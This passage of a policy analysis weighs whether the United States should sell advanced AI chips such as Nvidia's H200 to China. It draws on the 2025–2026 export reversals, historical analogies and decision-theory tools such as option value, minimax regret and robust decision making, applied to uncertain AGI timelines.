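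The numbers from the autumn are roughly consistent. A server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan, or $300,000, in mainland China in late 2025, a little under $40,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, enough for several companies to receive 10,000 each. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth more than $20 billion, so most of them cannot have been part of that quarter's sales.

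Chinese companies wanted far more than they received. By the end of October the same server cost more than 6 million yuan, CNA reports, and a server with Blackwell chips, which no one may legally sell to China, cost more than 20 million. Chinese commentators who favour buying argue that the country has the engineers and the uses for AI but lacks the computing power to train models quickly. Those who favour refusing worry about the next American cutoff, security, CUDA, and taking orders away from Chinese chipmakers when they need practice with large customers.

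Beijing compromised by rationing the chips. Companies could use a limited number of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but officials wanted them to favor Chinese chips for running finished models. This is close to the worst mix for the United States, because the H200s help China build better models while Huawei keeps the orders that would otherwise give Nvidia market share and keep engineers on CUDA. The small number of chips limits both the harm and the gains to the United States.

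It is hard to know how many H200s China would have accepted if Washington had made a simple, stable offer, because the American government stalled some licences and Nvidia stopped shipping a few days after Huang left. Still, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told reporters that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped. CSIS, which supports the sales, accepts that Beijing sees Chinese chips as the best long-run guarantee of its security.

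The Chinese government could also change its mind. Rationing makes sense while it thinks it has time to build its own industry, but if Chinese leaders came to expect AGI within two years, they would have good reason to put self-reliance aside and buy every chip on offer. Under an unlimited offer, China might therefore buy few chips if AGI is far off, when the United States would gain most from the sales, and many if AGI is close, when the sales would harm it most. A cap on sales, or the power to stop them quickly, would reduce that risk.

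### Whether sales replace Chinese chips or add to them

The Trump administration hoped that Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, depriving them of the revenue and feedback they need to improve. Some Chinese writers fear this too, which makes the effect plausible but doesn't establish whether it is happening now.

Suppose Alibaba buys 100,000 H200s and cancels an order for 40,000 Ascends. If Huawei has a waiting list, another Chinese company buys the 40,000 Ascends, and China ends up with 100,000 extra chips. American sales reduce Chinese production only if nobody else wants the Ascends and Huawei makes fewer of them. Huawei was short of chips throughout 2026, so nearly every imported H200 would have added to China's total.

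Competition could still hurt Huawei during a shortage by holding down its prices, which would leave it less profit to spend on expansion. The effect is probably small, because the Chinese state can replace the lost profit. Wang and Delach estimate state support for the local chip industry at as much as $70 billion.

Phillips-Robins thinks that if sales stay in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the H200s will replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented. Washington might welcome that, but as with the cancelled Ascend order, a smuggler who loses Alibaba as a customer will find another while H200 servers sell for three times their old price. Licensed sales would reduce smuggling only if they were large enough to push the price down, and sales that large would add a great deal of compute.

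Once Huawei has chips to spare, in 2034 for example, an H200 sold in China might well displace an Ascend, particularly if Huawei's processors are still several years behind. By then, though, Beijing would have little reason to let the H200 in. It has already considered requiring buyers to purchase a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order, and it can put domestic chips on official procurement lists. Sales can therefore shrink Huawei's market only while Huawei has spare capacity and Beijing still lets Nvidia's chips in. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 suggests that this period would be short.

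### The example of electricity

A different argument for patience comes from history. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) studies how general-purpose technologies affect military power. It defines these as technologies that keep improving, find uses across most of the economy, and bring their full benefits only when other technologies change to fit them. Electricity is its main example. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after owners redesigned the factory so that each machine had its own motor.

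Armies and navies were also slow to adopt electricity. Engineers had a practical dynamo in 1871 and a steam turbine generator in 1884, but electricity's military uses, including radio, searchlights, submarines and the aiming of guns, spread over several decades. Electricity also made the industry that supported the armed forces more productive. Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows the same timetable, counting from the machine learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects might come only around the 2050s.

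Ding and Dafoe also argue that such a technology favours countries with a broad civilian base of engineers and companies. Russia's army used electric mines early and worked hard to promote electrification, but the country had few trained people and no leading electrical company. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could listen to its radio orders. Russia lost the battle, and the Germans took 100,000 prisoners. To check whether Russia was simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe compare submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, and find the Russians much closer to the British. The test is sensible but small, and they warn against generalising from a single case.

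If they are right, the United States should train many people to use AI and help ordinary companies adopt it. Their argument gives little reason to sell chips abroad, because they attribute Britain's gains to having electrical engineers at home, not to the number of generators it sold to other countries.

The Russian case gives some support to the argument for leverage. Russia imported transformers, measuring instruments and submarine engines, some of them from Germany, and could not replace them when war cut off the supply. A country that sells its rival essential parts can therefore gain a great deal in a war, but the rival can also anticipate this. Chinese officials who restrict H200s because Washington might cut them off are trying to avoid the same dependence.

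The theory even provides an argument against selling to China. Russia in 1914 lacked the engineers to use what it imported, but China has many engineers and companies that already use AI in logistics, finance and manufacturing. If a shortage of computing power is slowing them down, as Chinese supporters of buying believe, American chips would speed up adoption across the Chinese economy, and Ding and Dafoe think adoption determines power in the long run. Ding is also wary of tighter chip controls, but for other reasons.

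AGI may spread faster than electricity did. Electricity was adopted slowly because factory owners had to understand the technology, redesign buildings and train workers. AI that matches skilled humans could do some of that work itself, including writing the software that connects it to a company's records. Ding and Dafoe, writing before ChatGPT existed, mention autonomy as a feature that electricity lacked, and they note some evidence that later general-purpose technologies have paid off faster. Armies would still need to buy equipment, test it and decide when to trust it, and AI could not do all of that for them. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 might reasonably guess that its military effects will take five or ten years rather than forty. In that case, customers abroad would still have some value, but there would be much less time to win them.

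### Satellites and spinning machines

Critics of export controls often cite American satellites. In 1999, after a scandal over American companies' work with Chinese launch providers, the United States began to regulate commercial satellites and their parts as munitions. European manufacturers then offered satellites without American parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets without permission from Washington. Congress let the government loosen the rules in 2013.

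That experience is more relevant to selling to third countries than to selling to China. The American companies lost customers who were not targets of the policy but disliked the paperwork and had another supplier. Today a buyer in Brazil who dislikes American licences can't get Huawei chips in comparable numbers, because Huawei cannot meet demand in China. In ten years Huawei could be closer to matching American supply.

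The older example is Britain, which banned exports of textile machinery from the 1770s until 1843 and for much of that time forbade skilled workers to emigrate. People got around both rules. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machines largely from memory. The British ban tells us little about withholding finished chips, because a skilled mechanic could copy a spinning machine, but nobody can build a modern chip just by studying one. The hard part is manufacturing it. The ban is a better warning about trying to withhold the knowledge of how to make chips, which Chinese engineers can acquire by working for foreign companies.

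After Britain lifted the ban, Platt Brothers, a Lancashire company, supplied much of the machinery for Japan's early cotton mills. By 1929 it was buying the rights to an automatic loom from Toyoda, a Japanese manufacturer, and in the 1930s Japanese mills overtook Lancashire in cloth exports. Selling did not keep Japan dependent, but it gave British manufacturers several decades of business, which is a real benefit if AGI is several decades away.

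### Selling to everyone else

Beijing cannot stop Nvidia from selling chips to Saudi Arabia, India or Brazil, so the gains there do not depend on Chinese policy, but they do depend on who uses the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese renters, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Nvidia earned money from those sales, but a data centre in Malaysia that works for ByteDance does little to make Malaysian companies depend on American technology. Jefferies' forecast gives a rough sense of how much business might be at risk from rules aimed mainly at such renting, though it may include sales that the new licences would only delay.

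The American government says it wants to keep the rest of this market. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Shutting out Chinese renters could help, because it would leave more chips for local companies whose engineers might stay with American software for years. But local demand would have to be large enough to replace the Chinese renters, and in a small country it may not be.

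Third-country buyers also have to believe that their supply will last. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully now needs American permission if it later supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS maintains that its rules have prohibited such renting since 2023, although it had earlier advised that they did not cover computing services. A Malaysian operator might comply with these rules and still want a second supplier. Chatham House thinks American unpredictability is one reason governments invest in their own AI infrastructure, and it advises like-minded countries to diversify.

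In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partnerships involving millions of advanced chips. Six months later, Phillips-Robins reports, the Commerce Department had approved 35,000. The delay reportedly came partly from security concerns and partly from Howard Lutnick's insistence that the Emiratis first make the investments they had promised in the United States. If so, Washington used the slow release as leverage and won concessions quickly, without decades of dependence on American chips. But a buyer who has waited six months for a small share of the promised chips has a reason to look for other suppliers.

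Buyers of AI chips currently have few alternatives to American suppliers. If Huawei's output stays as small as Epoch AI expects, Washington can take a year or two to check its customers in Riyadh or Jakarta without losing many of them to Chinese chips. Chinese models are a more immediate competitor, since anyone can download an open one and run it on Nvidia hardware. The case for selling quickly gets stronger as Huawei gets closer to being able to supply China and still export, because a country that has trained its engineers on American systems by then will find it more expensive to switch.

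## Which choice can be undone

The US government can ban chip sales or lift a ban with one announcement, but the effects of either policy last longer. Chinese companies keep the chips they have bought, and China keeps the factories and software it built because it could not buy chips. When nobody knows the date of AGI, a mistake is less serious if a later government can correct it.

### How long a sold chip matters

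The US government cannot recall an H200 once it is in a data centre in Shanghai. It can revoke the buyer's licence, but that only stops later shipments, so the damage from a mistaken sale depends on how long the chip stays useful and for what purposes. Rented computing is different because the provider can cut off access.

Chips stop being useful for training leading models sooner than for other work. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip design's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. It looked at five designs, from Nvidia's V100 onwards, that companies seem to have stopped using for such models. The median was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. The sample is small, and the figures are slightly high because companies often publish a model weeks or months after training it. The Institute for Progress also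 uses about four years, but it expects the period to shorten because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three.

These four years start when Nvidia releases a design, not when a customer buys the chip. The H200 came out in 2024, so if the past pattern holds, leading companies will train on it until about 2028. An H200 sold in early 2027 would have little more than a year of that period left. A Blackwell sold the same day, from a generation released in 2025, would have until about 2029.

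That pattern mostly describes companies that could buy each new generation when it appeared. Chinese companies legally cannot, so they may train on H200s well after American companies have moved on. DeepSeek probably did something similar. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia sold China weakened chips, the A800 and H800, until an update in October 2023 barred those too. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) judge in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before that update. If so, chips already in China when Washington corrected its rule helped produce the models that many people took in 2025 as proof that the controls had failed.

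This is an inference, because companies often don't disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of which hardware was used for at least 40 per cent of top models. But whether or not the inference about DeepSeek is right, the effects of allowing the wrong number of chips continue after the policy is corrected.

The mistake could have been large in 2026. Khaleej Times reports that the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If each counts as one H100, that is about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. If Beijing had let them all in, the tighter American rules of November would have come too late to affect them. Beijing did not let them all in, but a Chinese university with close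 ties to the army still bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist.

Chips also keep working after leading companies stop training on them. In a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, more than 95 per cent of the best-cooled GPUs survived three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, considers this better evidence than the popular claim that an AI chip lasts three years at most under heavy use, which he traced to an anonymous Google architect quoted by an anonymous investor. He also notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server built on the A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Newer chips run hotter and may fail sooner. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. At that rate, without repairs or replacements, 69 per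 cent of a cluster would still be working after four years and 57 per cent after six.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a working chip loses its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. Investors disagree about when that happens. Michael Burry, who has accused large technology companies of making their accounts look better than they are, says two or three years. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, the big cloud companies spread the cost over five or six years, but Amazon cut its figure for some equipment from six years to five.

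That dispute concerns a market where anyone with money can buy the next generation of chips. In China, where H200 servers have tripled in price, scarcity keeps a chip profitable for longer, and five or six years of running models is a reasonable guess. An H200 sold there in 2027 could then still be running AI workers in 2032. The sale can't be undone, but the chip would matter little after 2035, which limits how long it could do harm.

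### What a ban leaves behind

Factories and trained engineers last longer than chips. CSIS, which opposes further controls, says export controls have led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies worked harder on their own AI chips after 2022. Even if Washington lifted every control, Huawei would still have its designs and experience. Its customers would also have paid to switch from CUDA and would have to pay again to move back, so Huawei can benefit from the same lock-in that supporters of global diffusion hope to create for Nvidia.

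How much of this is due to denial depends on what China would have done anyway. The Institute for Progress thinks American sales would do little to deter Beijing, which restricts foreign chips to create demand for Chinese ones whatever Washington allows. On that view, a ban gives up few chances to slow Huawei. But the controls could still have sped up an industry that China was determined to build anyway. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much. Bringing self-sufficiency forward from, say, 2036 to 2034 would matter a great deal if AGI arrived in 2035, very little if it arrived in 2050, and not at all if it arrived in 2028.

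Beijing's spending makes the change harder to reverse. In February 2026, The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported that the government was directing support to Huawei, Cambricon and two recently listed chipmakers, MetaX and Moore Threads. Companies with state backing and public shareholders have good reason to oppose Nvidia's return.

Distrust also remains after a ban ends, and the way Washington lifted its H200 ban added to it. The US government routes the chips through American territory on their way from Taiwan to China so that it can legally collect its 25 per cent of the proceeds. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Chinese officials worry that the chips could arrive with hidden vulnerabilities.

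But much of the distrust comes from changes of policy rather than from withholding itself. Chatham House complains that Washington's "inconsistent and mercurial" policy makes it hard for Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to plan. A government that sells now, intending to stop if AGI looks close, would cause the same problem. When it stopped, the chips already sold would still be in China, and its customers would have a new reason to look for another supplier.

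### Nineteen months of reversals

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the American government changed its policy on selling AI chips to China several times, which gives some evidence of what reopening a market restores.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | A licence requirement halts exports of the H20 | Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion charge |
| July 2025 | The administration lets H20 sales resume | Chinese regulators ban imports of the H20 |
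| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump allows H200 sales, and BIS replaces its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review | Licences spread quickly, but the first deliveries take until the summer |
| November 2026 | BIS adds licence requirements for five countries and for data centres that serve Chinese customers | Nvidia stops shipping Hopper chips to China and pauses some orders in Southeast Asia |

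The United States lifted the H20 ban after only three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia eventually lost its entire Chinese market share because of the freeze on sales, and the American decision to reopen did not restore it. According to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026), China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but H200 sales there provided less than 1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

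Deliveries of the H200 to China lagged well behind permission to sell it. In March, Jensen Huang said that both governments had cleared sales and that Nvidia was restarting production. In May, ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any. They had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which Reuters traced to unexplained changes on the American side. By July, the list of licensed buyers had grown but deliveries remained negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent were getting their first chips, on condition that most of each company's allowance stayed outside the mainland. Those deliveries came about eight months after Trump's announcement.

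James concluded that the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. They did so partly because Beijing kept the H200 out. Buyers who pay three times the old price for an H200 server still want American chips, so if Nvidia is too late, the reason may be political rather than a lack of demand.

Reopening restored some sales, on terms that Washington set. Financial Express reports that, besides the cap at half of American purchases, exports could not reduce supply to American customers, buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

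The conditions also make the episode a poor test of how long a ban's effects last, because nobody can separate the damage from April 2025 from the reaction to the terms of January 2026. The strength of the chips mattered too, since Beijing barred the H20 but later let in some H200s, which are almost six times as powerful. Nvidia might have lost more under a longer ban, or won back more if sales had resumed with fewer conditions.

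Tightening export rules, like revoking a licence, can't remove chips that data centres already have, so Washington is threatening their future supply. The November rule gives data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster explains. Beijing said the rule violated understandings between the two governments, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, so this reversal may also reduce trust somewhat.

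None of these changes seems to have followed a revised estimate of when AGI will arrive. The H200 decision came after months of lobbying by Nvidia and a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the November rule to the scandal over Huang. Waiting for better information is useful only if the government acts on it.

### The value of waiting

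Economists have a theory of decisions like this. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. The owner can preserve the land now and develop it later, but can't restore it once it's developed. If the owner will learn more about what the land is worth, a positive expected gain isn't enough to justify building today, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, which showed that replacing uncertain future returns with their averages biases a decision towards the irreversible choice.

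Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which it gives up by building, and it should count that loss as part of the factory's cost. But waiting also has a cost, because the firm earns nothing from the factory in the meantime and a competitor may build first.

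In an example with invented numbers, never selling chips to China is worth 0, and AGI has a 0.2 chance of arriving early and a 0.8 chance of arriving late. Selling now is worth −20 if AGI arrives early and 8 if it arrives late. Selling one period later is still worth −20 if AGI arrives early, but only 6 if it arrives late, because some customers have gone elsewhere.

| Choice | Early (0.2) | Late (0.8) | Expected value |
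|---|---|---|---|
| Never sell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell now | −20 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Sell one period later, having learned nothing | −20 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Wait, learn which case it is, and sell only if late | 0 | 6 | 4.8 |

Selling now has an expected value of 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 8 = 2.4, so an official who compared it only with never selling would sell. Waiting to learn whether AGI will arrive early is worth 4.8, twice as much. Delay alone lowers the value from 2.4 to 0.8, but learning adds 4.0, because the government avoids a 0.2 chance of losing 20.

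The advantage of waiting depends on three of the invented numbers, one of which is the chance that AGI arrives early. With the other figures fixed, waiting is better when that chance is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. The chance is 30 per cent in the middling forecast described earlier and 5 per cent in the slow one, so someone who accepts the slow forecast should sell immediately.

The value of waiting also depends on how much the government learns. In the table, the government knows for certain after one period which case it is in. If its judgment is fallible but equally accurate in both cases, it has to be right about 73 per cent of the time for waiting to beat selling now. That is a demanding standard for a government relying on AI forecasts, which changed a lot within a few months in 2026. The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 will at least be easier to judge by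 the end of that year. If "early" means before 2030, the government won't know for certain until 2030.

CNA reported Trump's suggestion that Blackwell sales might be acceptable in two or three years. This is close to a policy of waiting, though his reason was the chip's age, not AGI. Two or three years from November 2026 is late 2028 or late 2029, when most of the early period will be over and the government will know much more about whether AGI is about to arrive.

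### How much a delay costs

The third number is the gain from selling later, which was originally 8. Waiting is worth 0.8 times that gain. If delay reduces the gain by more than five-eighths, to below 3, waiting is worth less than 2.4 and selling now is better. That reduction has to include any lasting harm from the extra period of withholding, such as a stronger Huawei.

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market went from substantial to almost nothing within about a year of April 2025, which looks like evidence of a much steeper fall. The gain might have been available in early 2025 and then disappeared because Washington withheld chips. But Beijing might have meant to limit American chips all along, in which case the gain was always small.

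The second possibility, that gains are small at both dates, does not support selling now. If the gains in the table are half as large, 4 for selling now and 3 for selling later, selling now is worth −0.8 and waiting to learn is worth 2.4. The case for selling now needs evidence that sales today would bring a gain that sales in 2029 could not. The administration hoped H200 sales would slow China's drive for chip independence, which would be such a gain. Nothing so far suggests that they have, although Nvidia may have sold too few chips for any effect to show.

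Other evidence suggests that the gain is shrinking slowly. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei also implies plenty of unmet demand for American chips through 2028. Of the leading developers that Hugging Face examined, only Zhipu had published documentation showing training on Huawei's Ascend chips. But other companies, including DeepSeek, have reportedly trained on them without saying so in their technical reports, so the move away from Nvidia may be further along than the documents show.

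The disadvantage of waiting could grow much larger after 2030. If Huawei can supply most Chinese customers by 2034, an American offer to sell chips that year would gain very little. The evidence for a slow decline covers a wait of two or three years, but not one of eight.

A fall in the price of H200 servers in China would be an early sign that the gain is shrinking, unless it happened because Beijing let in the 600,000 chips held in Hong Kong. DeepSeek's plan to train its next model mainly on Ascends in 2027 is another test. If the model is as good as its American rivals, other Chinese developers will have less reason to wait for Nvidia's chips.

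The calculation also changes when the buyer is not Chinese. If AGI arrives early, a chip in Brazil does much less harm than one in China, unless a Chinese company rents it or smugglers move it to China. If that harm is 5 instead of 20 and the other numbers stay the same, selling now is worth 5.4 and waiting is worth 4.8. The two choices are worth the same when the harm is 8. So a government could reasonably wait before selling to China while selling to Brazil straight away, as long as it can keep most of those chips out of Chinese hands.

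## Which policy holds up across the range of dates

Anthropic's case for withholding chips depends on transformative AI arriving by about 2028, and Brookings's case for selling them depends on superintelligence being far away. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls such pairs "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. He thinks researchers too often pick one of several hypotheses that fit the evidence, sometimes only because it is the simplest, and ignore the others when predicting a policy's effects. A government can instead compare its policies at every plausible date. It then has to decide what counts as a good outcome, which actions it can take, and how much it knows about their effects.

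### What each policy is worth at each date

The table compares withholding advanced chips from China with selling them freely there, assuming that American policy towards other countries stays the same. The numbers are invented. Higher numbers are better for the United States, and zero is the outcome if its chip policy made no difference. Anyone who disagrees with a number can replace it and redo the calculation.

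| | Early: before 2030 | Middle: 2030 to 2035 | Late: after 2035 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold from China | 10 | 4 | −4 |
| Sell freely to China | −10 | −2 | 4 |
| Advantage of withholding | 20 | 6 | −8 |

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the reasoning behind the early column. Export controls cut China's supply of compute, while American industrial policy and foreign partnerships add to the American supply. Strategists hope that together these will help the United States reach AGI with China as far behind as possible. If AGI arrives in 2029 and the lead matters as much as they think, withholding chips is very valuable and selling them is about equally harmful.

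In the middle column, withholding still helps, but it helps less because China will have had more time to make its own chips. Sales would do some harm, since an H200 sold in 2027 could still be running AI workers in 2032.

The payoffs change sign in the late column. Chips sold in 2027 will be out of use by then, so the policy matters only through its effects on Chinese factories, American customers and allied governments. Brookings favours selling in this case. The late payoffs are smaller than the early ones because Beijing may keep American chips out anyway.

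Neither policy dominates the other, meaning neither does at least as well in every column and better in at least one. If one did, policymakers could choose it without forecasting when AGI will arrive.

### The chance at which the ranking changes

Call the chances of early, middle and late arrival *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The expected value of a policy is its payoff in each case multiplied by the chance of that case, added up:

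- Withholding: 10*p*₁ + 4*p*₂ − 4*p*₃
- Selling freely: −10*p*₁ − 2*p*₂ + 4*p*₃
- Withholding minus selling: 20*p*₁ + 6*p*₂ − 8*p*₃

Withholding is better when the last line is above zero. The three chances add up to 1, so *p*₃ equals 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ and the line becomes 28*p*₁ + 14*p*₂ − 8. If *p*₂ is 0.3, withholding is better once *p*₁ exceeds 3.8 ÷ 28, or about 14 per cent. The break-even value of *p*₁ rises to about 19 per cent if *p*₂ is 0.2, and to about 24 per cent if *p*₂ is 0.1.

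On the illustrative forecasts described earlier, withholding beats selling by 13.7 on the fast forecast and by 3.2 on the middling one, while selling beats withholding by 5.2 on the slow one. The middling forecast gives early arrival only a 30 per cent chance, so an official with these payoffs can think that AGI will probably not arrive before 2030 and still want to withhold.

The result also depends on when chips become decisive, so two officials who agree on the date of AGI can favour different policies. Chips may become decisive when AI systems take over AI research, a few years before AGI, which would move some probability into earlier columns. Changing the middling forecast to 40 per cent early, 20 per cent middle and 40 per cent late raises the advantage of withholding from 3.2 to 6. Jeffrey Ding expects armies and economies to take decades to absorb AI, which would move probability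 into later columns. With 10 per cent early, 20 per cent middle and 70 per cent late, selling has the advantage, by 2.4.

### Choosing without trusting the forecasts

The forecasts moved so much in 2026 that an official might refuse to use any of them. In decision theory, the simplest rule for that situation is maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. Withholding can do no worse than −4 and selling can fall to −10, so maximin favours withholding.

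Awkwardly, maximin's choice can depend on losses that chip policy does not affect. Suppose that a world without AGI before 2036 turns out poor and stagnant, which lowers the payoff of both policies in that world by 30. The worst result is now −34 for withholding and −26 for selling, so maximin favours selling, even though chip policy makes exactly the same difference as before.

Regret avoids this problem because it compares policies within one case at a time. A policy's regret is how much worse it does in a case than the best policy for that case. Withholding has a regret of 0 if AGI comes early, 0 in the middle case and 8 if it comes late. Selling has regrets of 20, 6 and 0 in the same cases. The minimax regret rule, which decision theorists usually trace to the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), favours the policy whose greatest regret is smallest,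 which here is withholding, with 8 against 20. A policy with a small greatest regret is close to the best in every case. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023), a paper on choosing medical doses, recommends the rule partly because it lacks the extreme pessimism of maximin.

Minimax regret does not weight cases by their probability, so it would favour withholding even if everyone agreed that the chance of AGI before 2030 was one in a thousand. Someone who accepts the slow forecast and follows the rule gives up 5.2 in expected value to guard against a case they consider unlikely.

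Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the rule's result. Suppose a third policy, selling China chipmaking equipment as well as chips, would be worth −30 early, −5 in the middle case and 20 late. Its greatest regret is 40, so it would not be chosen. But it raises the best late payoff from 4 to 20, which raises the late regret of withholding from 8 to 24. Selling chips alone is now the best choice under the rule, because its greatest regret is only 20. An official who uses this rule needs to choose carefully which policies to compare.

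Researchers at RAND developed a third approach, robust decision making. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes presented it as a way to design near-term policies that fit a wide range of long-run futures, using sustainable development as their example. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains it as ordinary risk analysis done backwards. Analysts start with a plan, simulate it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. Then they change the plan and test it again.

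RAND, for example, tested a Southern California water agency's 2005 plan, which had ignored climate change, under 200 sets of assumptions. In 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate. The expensive cases had three things in common: precipitation fell by at least 10 per cent, at least 3 per cent less of it seeped into the aquifers, and climate change cut imported water more than expected. Any one of these alone did little harm. RAND then tested a version with the same first steps in which the agency reviewed supply and demand every five years and responded to a widening gap. This reduced the number of expensive cases to about 30.

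In another study, RAND asked whether a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance would save taxpayers money, varying 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack costing more than $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would decide to pay. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay none of these losses and concluded that the guarantee would be costly. Under almost any other assumption, the guarantee would save taxpayers money.

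Applied to chips, the method would identify what an official must believe to justify selling them instead of withholding them. With the payoffs above and a 30 per cent chance of middle arrival, selling is the better choice only if the official puts the chance of early arrival below 14 per cent. People don't have to agree on a probability to use the method, but they need a model of how the policy leads to its results and a standard for what counts as failure. The water agency had both. For chips, analysts can estimate how sales change the compute ratio and, much less reliably, how the ratio changes the lead in models. Nobody has a tested model of how a lead of some months changes national power.

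The answer also depends on how much regret is acceptable. If the limit is 8, withholding is robust across the three dates and selling is not. If the limit is 6, neither pure policy is robust.

A plan like the water agency's also needs something to measure. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials revise a long-timeline assumption if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. But the review says that watching and adjusting may not work if AGI comes in the late 2020s, since the most important decisions might have to be made before the evidence arrives.

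### Selling part of the quantity

A government could also sell Chinese companies some fraction of the chips they want. If harm and benefit both rise in proportion to sales, the expected value of this policy is a weighted average of the values of withholding and selling, so it never beats both. On the middling forecast, withholding is worth 1.8 and selling is worth −1.4, and every split falls between them. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) makes the general point that a planner who maximises expected value will rarely mix two options, while one who follows minimax regret always mixes them if neither dominates.

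The regret calculation shows why. If the government withholds a share *w* of the chips, its regret is 20(1 − *w*) in the early case and 8*w* in the late one. Raising *w* lowers the early regret and raises the late one, so the greatest regret is smallest where the two are equal, at *w* = 20 ÷ 28, or about 71 per cent. Both regrets are then 5.7, and the regret in the middle case is only 1.7. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives the general formula, which Manski proved in 2007. If the law rules out a split, the calculation favours withholding all the chips, because 71 per cent is more than half.

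The 71 per cent split has lower regret, but it does worse than the best policy under each forecast. On the middling forecast it is worth 0.9, half as much as withholding everything. On the slow forecast it is worth −1.0, compared with 2.7 for selling freely and −2.5 for withholding everything. An official who trusts one forecast has no reason to accept that loss, but one who thinks both are reasonable might.

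Maximin also favours a split. Withholding half the chips yields 0 if AGI comes early, 1 in the middle case and 0 if it comes late, so the worst result is 0 instead of −4.

Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, argued that governments should usually split between an old policy and a new one, choosing how much of each to use, unless a split has large fixed costs or conflicts with a moral duty. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity*, considered planners who give different treatments to people who look identical. That works in medicine because one patient's drug does not reach another patient, but companies can share computing power. If Washington licensed chip sales to Tencent and refused Alibaba, Alibaba might rent Tencent's machines. A split would therefore have to limit the total computing power that China receives.

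Checking buyers and auditing their data centres might cost nearly as much for a few chips as for many. If running the split costs more than 2.3 on the table's scale, the split's greatest regret rises above 8 and withholding everything is better.

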